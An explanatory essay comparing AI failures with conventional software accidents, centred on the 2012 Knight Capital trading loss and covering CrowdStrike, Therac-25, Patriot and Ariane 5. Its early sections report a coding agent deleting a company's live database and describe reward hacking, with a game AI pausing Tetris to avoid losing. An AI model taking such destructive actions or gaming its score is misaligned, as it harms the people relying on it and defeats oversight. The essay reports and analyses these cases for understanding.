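# AI failures and conventional software accidents: what the comparison with Knight Capital shows

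## Written programs, trained models and the words for their failures

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the accident as a warning, although Knight's software was conventional code written by hand. This raises the question of how closely such accidents resemble the harms that AI systems cause.

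### Writing a program and training a model

A conventional program is a list of explicit instructions that programmers write in a formal language. Knight's order router is a useful example because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described it closely in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The router split a customer's large order into small ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in it counted the shares already traded and stopped the router once the count reached the size of the customer's order. A programmer can find the lines that do this and work out, at least in principle, what will happen if someone moves them.

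Developers test such a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with what they expected. A test of the counter might feed in an order for 1,000 shares and check that the router stops at 1,000. The result holds only for the inputs tried and the version of the code tested, so careful developers repeat their tests after every change. The next step is installation, or deployment, in which somebody copies the finished program onto the machines that will run it and sets its flags, the switches that turn particular functions on or off. This step can go wrong by itself, as it did at Knight, where the new program reached only seven of the eight machines.

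A trained model gets its behaviour by another route. Its developers do write code, but the code describes a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called weights, of which a large language model has billions. The weights start out random and the output is gibberish. Training then sets the model a task, usually to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a great mass of text, and measures how badly it does. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

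loss = −ln p(correct word)

A model that gave the correct word a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7. The training program calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

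It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Most commercial models then go through further training, in which people or automated graders score whole answers and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes rules for grammar or politeness at any stage.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from a team at Google, explains that developers need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the behaviour they want in program logic without relying on data. The drawback is that the parts of the system can no longer be isolated from one another. If one input starts to behave differently, the weight that the model puts on all its other inputs may change too, a principle the team abbreviated as CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." A programmer could not move a model's habit of apologising,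 for example, as one could move Knight's counter, because no particular line of code contains it.

After training, developers steer a model with instructions in plain language, which the surrounding software places ahead of the user's request. These instructions make the wanted behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it. Developers turn the model into an AI agent by putting it in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. The model returns text. If the text is a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. If the model writes a mistaken command in this loop, the program runs it, whereas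 a chatbot would only display it.

### A model inside ordinary code

An AI product therefore contains a lot of software that is written rather than trained. Sculley and colleagues suggested that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which carries data into and out of the learning part. This is a rough guess about systems built from general-purpose packages, and lines of code are a poor measure of influence when so much of the system's behaviour depends on the trained weights. Still, it shows that an AI product has a lot of code in which conventional software faults can occur.

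On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a Utah company that supplies software to car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database. According to mhsu2112's prototype accident report in *9 seconds*, the agent ran inside Cursor, a program for writing code, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single request to Railway, the service that held the database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. The trained model produced the request, but the rest of the accident was conventional: Railway's interface accepted the request as properly authenticated, the backups visible to customers were lost with the database, and the latest backup held elsewhere was about three months old. Engineers could fix all of these problems without changing the model, but they would still not know why it had produced the request.

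### Fault, failure, edge case, reward hacking

A fault, or bug, is a mistake in a program, its settings or its installation that can make it behave wrongly. A failure is behaviour that departs from what the system's makers intended, whatever the cause. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, make the same distinction but call a fault an "error". They treat an error as a standing condition and a failure as an event it may lead to. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another place in the code, which broke the old function, and nobody tested that function again. This fault did no harm until 2012 because Knight had stopped using the function in 2003. In one of Scott and Yampolskiy's examples of a failure, traffic cameras in New Orleans ticketed parked cars for speeding. This counts as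 a failure even before anyone knows whether a sensor, a setting or a line of code caused it.

An edge case is a rare input or combination of conditions that designers did not consider or test. In China, a facial recognition system for catching jaywalkers publicly shamed a woman after mistaking her photograph on the side of a bus for her. Scott and Yampolskiy class this failure as foreseeable but very difficult to prevent.

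Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, describes an AI that had learned to play old Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game just before the final brick, so it never lost. Every instruction worked correctly. The mistake was in the choice of score, and a programmer who searched the code for errors might well have missed it. Much of the disagreement about AI failures is over whether to class this kind of mistake with the broken counter or separately.

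The border between AI failures and other software failures is not sharp in the literature either. Scott and Yampolskiy concede that some of their cases may look just like ordinary software failures, and their list includes a bug in Apple's FaceTime that let people listen in on others. They keep such cases because they think the systems involved are close enough to AI to indicate how it might fail. That assumes much of what the comparison with Knight has to establish.

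### How Knight entered writing about AI

The comparison predates the current generation of AI. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) reports that Sculley's team mentioned Knight in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. The team's longer 2015 paper certainly mentions it. That paper is about technical debt, the programmer Ward Cunningham's term for the long-term burden engineers take on when they work fast. One example it lists is the dead experimental codepath. An engineer who wants to try another method adds it to the live program as a branch behind a condition, because that is easier than building a separate copy, and the branch stays after the trial ends. Ten of these on/off switches have 1,024 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million, so testing them all soon becomes hopeless.

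Sculley and colleagues call Knight "a famous example of the dangers here", put the loss at $465 million and blame it, "apparently", on obsolete experimental codepaths. They were right to hedge, because the SEC's order describes the obsolete code as a function that Knight had once used in its business and then discontinued, with no hint of an experiment. The discrepancy hardly affects their argument, since abandoned code is dangerous whatever its origin. The paper's larger claim is that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of traditional code and a further set of their own. Knight is an example only of the problems inherited from traditional code, and the paper does not present it as evidence for the others.

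Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used the case to make a point about control. *Army of None* misdates the accident to 31 July but stresses the point relevant to weapons, that Knight had no "kill switch" and so the software kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. Scharre concludes that an autonomous system is dangerous in a high-stakes setting, above all when people cannot intervene. That conclusion hardly depends on whether the software was written or trained.

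Scharre's earlier CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, illustrates the reasoning with two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator has picked, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both used the same flawed targeting algorithm, the Harpy would be more likely to attack the wrong target.

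Knight is a weaker comparison for the disaster Scharre fears most, a "flash war" in which rival automated systems escalate faster than anyone can respond. Scharre compares Knight to a runaway gun, because the damage stayed largely within one firm. In the book, Scharre compares the flash crash of May 2010 to a forest fire. Automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly a tenth in minutes during that crash. Markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre pointed out in *Foreign Policy* (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent.

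*The origins of an incident* (McCallum, 2023) extends the Knight case to every company that uses software, AI or robotics in a highly connected environment. It stresses that several events at Knight, each fairly harmless by itself, happened to combine. This is close to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident.

By 2026 the comparison was being applied to AI agents. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod describes the Knight Capital accident as a failure of the institution around the machine, in which warning e-mails arrived before the market opened and nobody treated them as warnings. meelod concludes that a system can be useful long before anyone can govern it, so a company should decide in advance what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may carry out with approval and what it may not do at all.

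meelod is also candid about where the analogy breaks. A trading program buys and sells, so a limit on its holdings has a clear meaning, while an agent may write code, send messages and spend money, and no single number caps all of that. Records of an agent's actions may not explain them. An agent's behaviour can also shift when a supplier updates the model, so that an old approval no longer covers the system in use. This last difference is smaller than it looks, since Knight's change of 2005 also disabled a function that had once worked.

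Unmitigated Risk's post *AI Agent Security* uses Knight to introduce the danger of agents that find "novel paths to their objectives", but the case does not illustrate that danger. Knight's router followed an old instruction on a machine where nobody expected that instruction to be.

### Four questions for the comparison

The Knight Capital accident has thus supported claims about code, control and institutions. An AI system could resemble Knight's system in one of these respects and differ in the others, so the comparison is clearer as four separate questions.

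Investigators traced Knight's losses to particular code on a particular server. An AI failure has a comparable cause if someone can find a similarly specific condition, change it, and have good grounds to expect that the failure will not return. An agent's excessive permissions would meet this test, but a tendency spread across billions of weights might not.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server before the accident, and that retesting in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Both checks depend on the checker knowing what the correct result looks like. Such checks are harder for developers who turned to training because they could not write down the correct behaviour.

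An automatic limit on orders can stop software without anyone knowing why it is misbehaving, so there is reason to hope that such a limit would also work for a trained model. But it needs a quantity to count and a threshold at which to cut the system off, and for an agent with many tools there may be no obvious choice of either.

Responsibility may be harder to assign when an AI agent fails than it was in Knight's case. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges over its own inadequate safeguards (SEC, 2013). An AI agent may involve a model's developer, a company that built a product on the model and a customer who gave the product access to a database. Under negligence law, which deals with carelessness, liability depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Better Markets, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, asks in its post *when the machine decides liability*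 how anyone can judge foreseeability when a model does something that no engineer designed.

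## The Knight Capital accident of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City, New Jersey, that carried out share orders for other brokers and their customers. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest public account of its accident is the order the SEC issued in October 2013 to settle its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

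### An old function and a reused flag

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start its Retail Liquidity Program on 1 August 2012. The program was a one-year trial meant to attract small investors' orders with better prices. For its customers to take part, Knight had to change its order router, SMARS, which split up what the SEC calls "parent" orders.

The function Knight had stopped using in 2003 was called Power Peg. Knight had not deleted it from SMARS, and other code could still call it. Its share counter had been broken since 2005, when Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program to use it in another application.

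The 2012 update needed a flag to mark orders for the new programme. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and they meant to delete Power Peg in the same update so that the flag would have only one meaning. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account that its writer describes as second- or third-hand, plausibly explains that they reused the flag because the order format had no room for another.

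The plan worked only if every server ran the new code. On a server with the new code, the flag marked an order for the NYSE's programme, but on a server with the old code it still started Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check installations on SMARS. It also had no written procedure for them, although other groups in the firm had written procedures.

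### An order for 1,000 shares

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router sends the order out in lots of 100. Before each lot, the program works out how much remains:

shares still to buy = size of parent order − shares counted as bought

Each time an exchange reports that it has executed a lot, the counter adds 100. After ten lots, no shares are left to buy and the router stops. If the count never reaches Power Peg's calculation, the number still to buy stays at 1,000 no matter how many lots the exchanges execute.

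| Lots executed | Shares bought | Still to buy, with the counter | Still to buy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 (router stops) | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,100 | – | 1,000 |
| 19,000 | 1,900,000 | – | 1,000 |

The SEC did not publish Knight's code, so the table is a simplification, but its figures are close to the real ones. On 1 August Power Peg handled 212 parent orders, which resulted in more than 4 million executions totaling 397 million shares, or about 99 shares per execution. The average parent order produced about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares. Over 45 minutes, executions averaged about 1,500 a second, or about seven a second for each parent order. At that rate the customer in the example would have had all 1,000 shares in about a second and a half.

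### From 8:01 to 10:15

At 8:01 a.m. one of Knight's internal systems began sending e-mails about a separate batch of orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

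When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

The effect was visible outside Knight almost at once. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that trading volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58 at about six times the average. The NYSE's chief executive said that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening.

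Senior staff at Knight could also see large positions building up. The unwanted shares went into account 33, where Knight temporarily kept holdings that its systems could not match to an order. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from. They looked through eight sets of software before they found out, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, which relied on two people briefed on the matter.

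In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new program from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg as well. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reported that Knight had shut the software down by 10:15.

By then Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy. Its own trading had moved the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume. According to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), the losses seemed to arise when the firm sold the overpriced shares back into the market. The NYSE cancelled trades only if the price was at least 30% away from its level at the start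 of trading, which was true of six of the 140 stocks it reviewed.

Knight first put the loss at $440 million. It later raised the total to $461.1 million, including $457.6 million in trading losses, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. The loss was about 7% of the two positions combined and far more than the firm's second-quarter revenue of $289 million. On 6 August a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for most of the company. Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm, in July 2013.

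### The "new trading algorithm"

Many accounts blame a new trading algorithm, a mistake that probably came from an ambiguous sentence in Knight's own statement. In that statement, issued on 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) linked the erroneous orders to its "installation of trading software" and said it had removed the software. Popper's article of the same day reported that the company blamed new trading software, and Fortune guessed that Knight had tried to upgrade "its own algorithm". Morris (2012), in *Knight Capital Should Receive Time-out for Trading Errors*, wrote that Knight had "apparently" rushed an untested new algorithm to market. Eight days later, The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) attributed the losses to "an algorithm run amok". The idea also appears in writing on AI, where *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes the loss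 to "a bug in a trading algorithm".

The new code worked on all seven servers that had it, and the code that malfunctioned was at least nine years old. The word "algorithm" is not wrong, since the SEC calls SMARS an algorithmic router, but a trading algorithm usually means one that decides what to buy and when. SMARS carried out decisions that customers had already made. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, tried to make this distinction on 2 August, calling the accident "an infrastructure problem" and denying that it involved quantitative trading tools. Better information was available within weeks. Bloomberg News reported that an installation had reactivated old software, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*, a business-school commentary, repeated a Wall Street Journal report that the new system had worked and the old one had gone wrong.

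The Knight accident was less like an AI accident than the popular version suggests, because that version describes a novel program that makes its own decisions and behaves unpredictably. The new program would probably have passed more rigorous tests, although the popular version implies that Knight should have tested it harder.

Later accounts also include smaller details that the SEC's findings do not support. A lecture for the university course CITS5501 describes Power Peg as a test program that made bad trades on purpose, whereas the SEC describes it as a function that Knight had used in its business. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account, says one server was missed because an installation script could not connect to it and reported success anyway. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) presents a similar story as fact. The SEC found only that a technician did not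 copy the code to that server, and the online account also gets a basic fact wrong, giving SMARS ten servers instead of eight.

Careful accounts of the accident are also easy to find. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, describe dormant code that was unexpectedly triggered. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), on trading systems built from language models, uses Knight as an example of a failure "with no attacker".

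### Rule 15c3-5 and the missing controls

The SEC's case was its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls must reject orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear to be mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must document the controls and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

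Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them came before SMARS, in the systems that received and managed customers' orders. At the router itself, nothing compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no procedure halted SMARS if its output became abnormal. Knight did cap the price of orders there at 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the opening and intended them for the opening auction.

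Knight had also set a $2 million limit on account 33, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the day's average rate, the stray orders would have exceeded that limit in about a second. Knight had no automatic limit for the firm as a whole. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON raised no alarms, fell behind when volume was high and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

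The SEC also found gaps in Knight's procedures. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and no protocol required them to retest unused code after it was changed. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, it largely listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, although the rule required him to certify that Knight did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

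Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its market-making desks kept using the test data when trading began on Monday and generated price quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding the test data to a checklist. These were sensible precautions against a repeat of the same accident, but they did not protect Knight against erroneous orders from a different system with a different fault, which it faced ten months later. The SEC concluded that the firm had reacted too narrowly and had not asked why its controls failed to limit the harm.

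### Allspaw's objection

About two weeks after the SEC published its order, the engineer John Allspaw warned his colleagues against reading it as an explanation. His post on the blog Kitchen Soap, *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, starts from postmortems, the reviews in which engineers try to establish how a failure unfolded for the people involved, so that the organisation can prevent similar ones. A regulator only has to show where a firm's practice departed from the rules. Allspaw thought that the SEC had done this properly, but he objected that engineers would mistake the result for a postmortem.

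He objects most of all to counterfactuals, statements about what Knight "could have" or "failed to" do. They describe events that did not happen, and they leave out why the actual decisions seemed sensible to the people who made them. The SEC did not report how many messages like the 97 e-mails the same employees got on an ordinary day, so the e-mails may have looked less alarming to them than to a reader who knows about the $460 million loss. The team's decision to remove the new program is also understandable, since going back to the last working version is a common response when trouble follows an update. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes "automated rollback" among the controls it draws from the case. At Knight, the rollback caused seven more servers to run Power Peg, and an automated rollback would have done the same thing faster.

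Allspaw also accuses the SEC of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. He argues that terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" are so loose that controls count as adequate until an accident happens. By that logic Knight's controls were adequate on 31 July, but the SEC dated the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the accident. Still, the SEC brought the case only after the accident, and Allspaw is right that the wording of the rule left firms to decide which controls were enough.

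Allspaw's list of open questions is the most useful part of his post. What convinced the technician that all eight servers had the new program? Had the "Power Peg disabled" messages appeared before, and did anyone trust them? What made the team think that a rollback would help? However, he is wrong to fault the SEC for not explaining why Knight moved the counter in 2005. The SEC explained that Knight wanted to use the counter in another application, but it did so in the legal part of the order, which Allspaw skipped as a restatement of rules.

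The sharpest reply came from a commenter who signed as JC and argued that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance, and that an order router needs an independent gateway to limit the damage whatever goes wrong inside it. Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact and that ten firms would read "appropriate" in ten ways. JC's argument is stronger on the size of the loss. A threshold that blocked orders would have kept the loss small no matter what the technician believed or why the team chose a rollback, so Allspaw's claim that the SEC's passage on capital thresholds had little value for explanation or prevention is hard to accept. The threshold would not have explained the technician's belief or the team's choice, and the public record on both is still thin.

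Another commenter, Richard Cook, doubted that even Allspaw's ideal review was possible. Experiments show that people who know how an event ended still judge it with hindsight after being warned about the bias. Investigators also tend to list only the causes they think someone can change, which is why, as Cook observed, air accident reports do not list gravity as a cause. A regulator finds breaches of regulations where an engineer would presumably find engineering problems.

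### Which part was the bug?

Knight had two clear bugs: the broken counter in the code and the server missed during installation. The reused flag is a borderline case because it was a risky design but would have done no harm if Knight had updated all eight servers.

Each of these conditions was necessary for the accident. With a working counter, the eighth server would still have run an obsolete function, but it would have stopped at the right number of shares. If the technician had updated that server, it would no longer have contained Power Peg. If Knight had used a new flag, it would not have started the old program. Allspaw's objection applies to counterfactuals about people, whereas these concern code. An engineer with a copy of the old program could run it and see what it did with each flag.

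The fault in the counter is best described as a "bug" because it was in the code that misbehaved, and it explains why the orders did not stop. The flag and the missed server explain why the trouble came on 1 August 2012, after seven years without incident. Knight had also never built limits into the router, and their absence was not a coding mistake that a programmer could have corrected. With such limits, Knight would have had the same bug but lost much less money. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) is therefore right to conclude that the failure was "not just a coding error".

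"Untested edge case" is a poorer description because the input was ordinary. Knight received small retail orders on the day it expected them, for the programme it had prepared for. "Untested" is accurate, since nobody had tested Power Peg after 2005 or checked the eighth server, and the combination of old code, new flag and broken counter was rare. But only the state of one server was unusual, and comparing the software on all eight would have revealed it even if nobody had thought of Power Peg.

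The general danger was also already known. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the rule, describes a hypothetical malfunctioning algorithm that places the same kind of order 1,000 times a second. At 300 shares per order and $20 per share, a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 executions a second for 45 minutes.

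## Other software accidents and the cases nobody tested

Knight's router failed on ordinary orders, but several other software accidents began with a case nobody had tested. Four of them have unusually clear public records: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of 1985 to 1987, the failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers worldwide in July 2024.

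All four accidents can be called software bugs, but that term covers different kinds of mistakes. Developers may never have tested a particular input. They may have reused old code in conditions its programmers hadn't considered, much as Knight reused an old flag. Or the program may have correctly followed a specification that was wrong. Most of these accidents involved more than one such mistake.

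### CrowdStrike: the 21st field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company updates this software in two ways. It releases new versions of the program after long testing. Between versions, it sends out small files of matching rules that describe suspicious activity, and it treats these files as configuration data rather than code.

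In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code that fed information to the rules supplied only 20. A rule can use a wildcard for a field, which matches anything, so the program never has to read the value. The company's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The first rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked without trouble.

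On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which did require a particular value in the 21st field. The program looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed, causing Windows to crash too. CrowdStrike had checked the new rules with a separate validation program. But that program relied on the definition, which specified 21 fields, so it repeated the original mistake and passed the rules.

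The CrowdStrike bug is the most ordinary of the four. Somebody miscounted, and a single test with a real value in the last field would have revealed the mistake. CrowdStrike fixed it by supplying the missing value. The company also added a check on the length of the list and began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a few machines. A staged release would have limited the damage in July even if every other mistake had remained. The product also contains trained models, but the crash came entirely from the conventional software around them.

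### Therac-25: a correction typed too fast

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. The danger in any such machine is that it may fire the strong beam without the target and filter in place.

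On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator made the common mistake of typing "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. The operator moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", pressed return to move past the other entries and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed far too small a dose. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. A second patient at Tyler received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died within three weeks.

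Leveson and Turner trace these two overdoses to parts of the program that ran at the same time. One part read the operator's entry, set the beam strength and then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. For most of that time, it missed any further changes to the entry. Another part used the latest entry to position the turntable. If the operator finished the correction within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The software apparently did not check that the two settings agreed. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first.

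The untested condition was therefore typing speed, since the letters typed were normal. AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the first Tyler malfunction and could not. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce it at will, which took practice. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. AECL had claimed 2,700 hours of testing for the software, but its quality assurance manager later clarified that this meant 2,700 hours "of use".

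A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. As the machine got ready, its program ran through one routine several hundred times and added 1 to a variable on each pass. Any value except zero triggered a check of the turntable. But the variable was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255:

255 + 1 → 0

The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner found that the overdose occurred because the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes. AECL fixed the bug by assigning the variable a fixed value instead of incrementing it.

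AECL's reasons for confidence now look very weak. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the accident but blamed a switch. It redesigned the way the machine sensed the turntable's position and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more patients received overdoses after the redesign.

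The older Therac-20 contained the same software fault that was behind the Tyler deaths on the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use the Therac-20. The students made a lot of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that particular sequences of corrections set off the fault. It was only a nuisance on that machine because separate protective circuits stopped the beam. The Therac-25 shared some of the older machines' software, but AECL relied on software for much of this protection. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety depends on the whole system in which software is used, and that long use in one machine does not make code safe in another.

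### Patriot: a tenth of a second in binary

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the battery's computer had looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

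After a Patriot radar detects a possible missile, the software calculates where the missile should appear next and examines only that area, called the range gate. The calculation depends on the time. The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. Its binary digits run on for ever (0.000110011001100...), and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the number short.

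GAO published the accumulated error but not the error in each tenth of a second. Its figures match what happens if the computer keeps 23 binary digits after the point:

0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, of which the computer keeps 838,860

error per tenth of a second = 0.8 ÷ 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

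The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours. The range gate's shift equals the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, so GAO's result of 687 metres implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere in the same report, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because by GAO's figures the Patriot lost a Scud once the range gate had moved about 137 metres.

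| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres, GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target lost) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The calculation was accurate enough for the Patriot's original job. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. After three hours, the error against such an aircraft would have been about seven metres. An engineer who checked the code against those requirements would have had little reason to reject it. The rounding became dangerous when the Army used the Patriot against much faster targets and crews left it running in one place for days.

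"Untested" is also only partly accurate, since users had already found the problem. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which managed the software for the Army, received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. The system would lose a target at a 50% shift, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so the limit was about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not work this out and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

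### Ariane 5: the flight path missing from the specification

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Six weeks later, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The system's software came almost unchanged from the smaller Ariane 4.

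One function in that software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight, so that the ground crew could quickly resume a countdown stopped at the last moment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would run the same software.

The function calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It held the result as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The Board did not publish the values, but an invented one illustrates the problem. Suppose the quantity grew in proportion to velocity and had reached 10,000 at some point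 in an Ariane 4 flight:

Ariane 4: 10,000, which fits

Ariane 5: 5 × 10,000 = 50,000, which does not fit

When the real number grew too large, the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke up the rocket.

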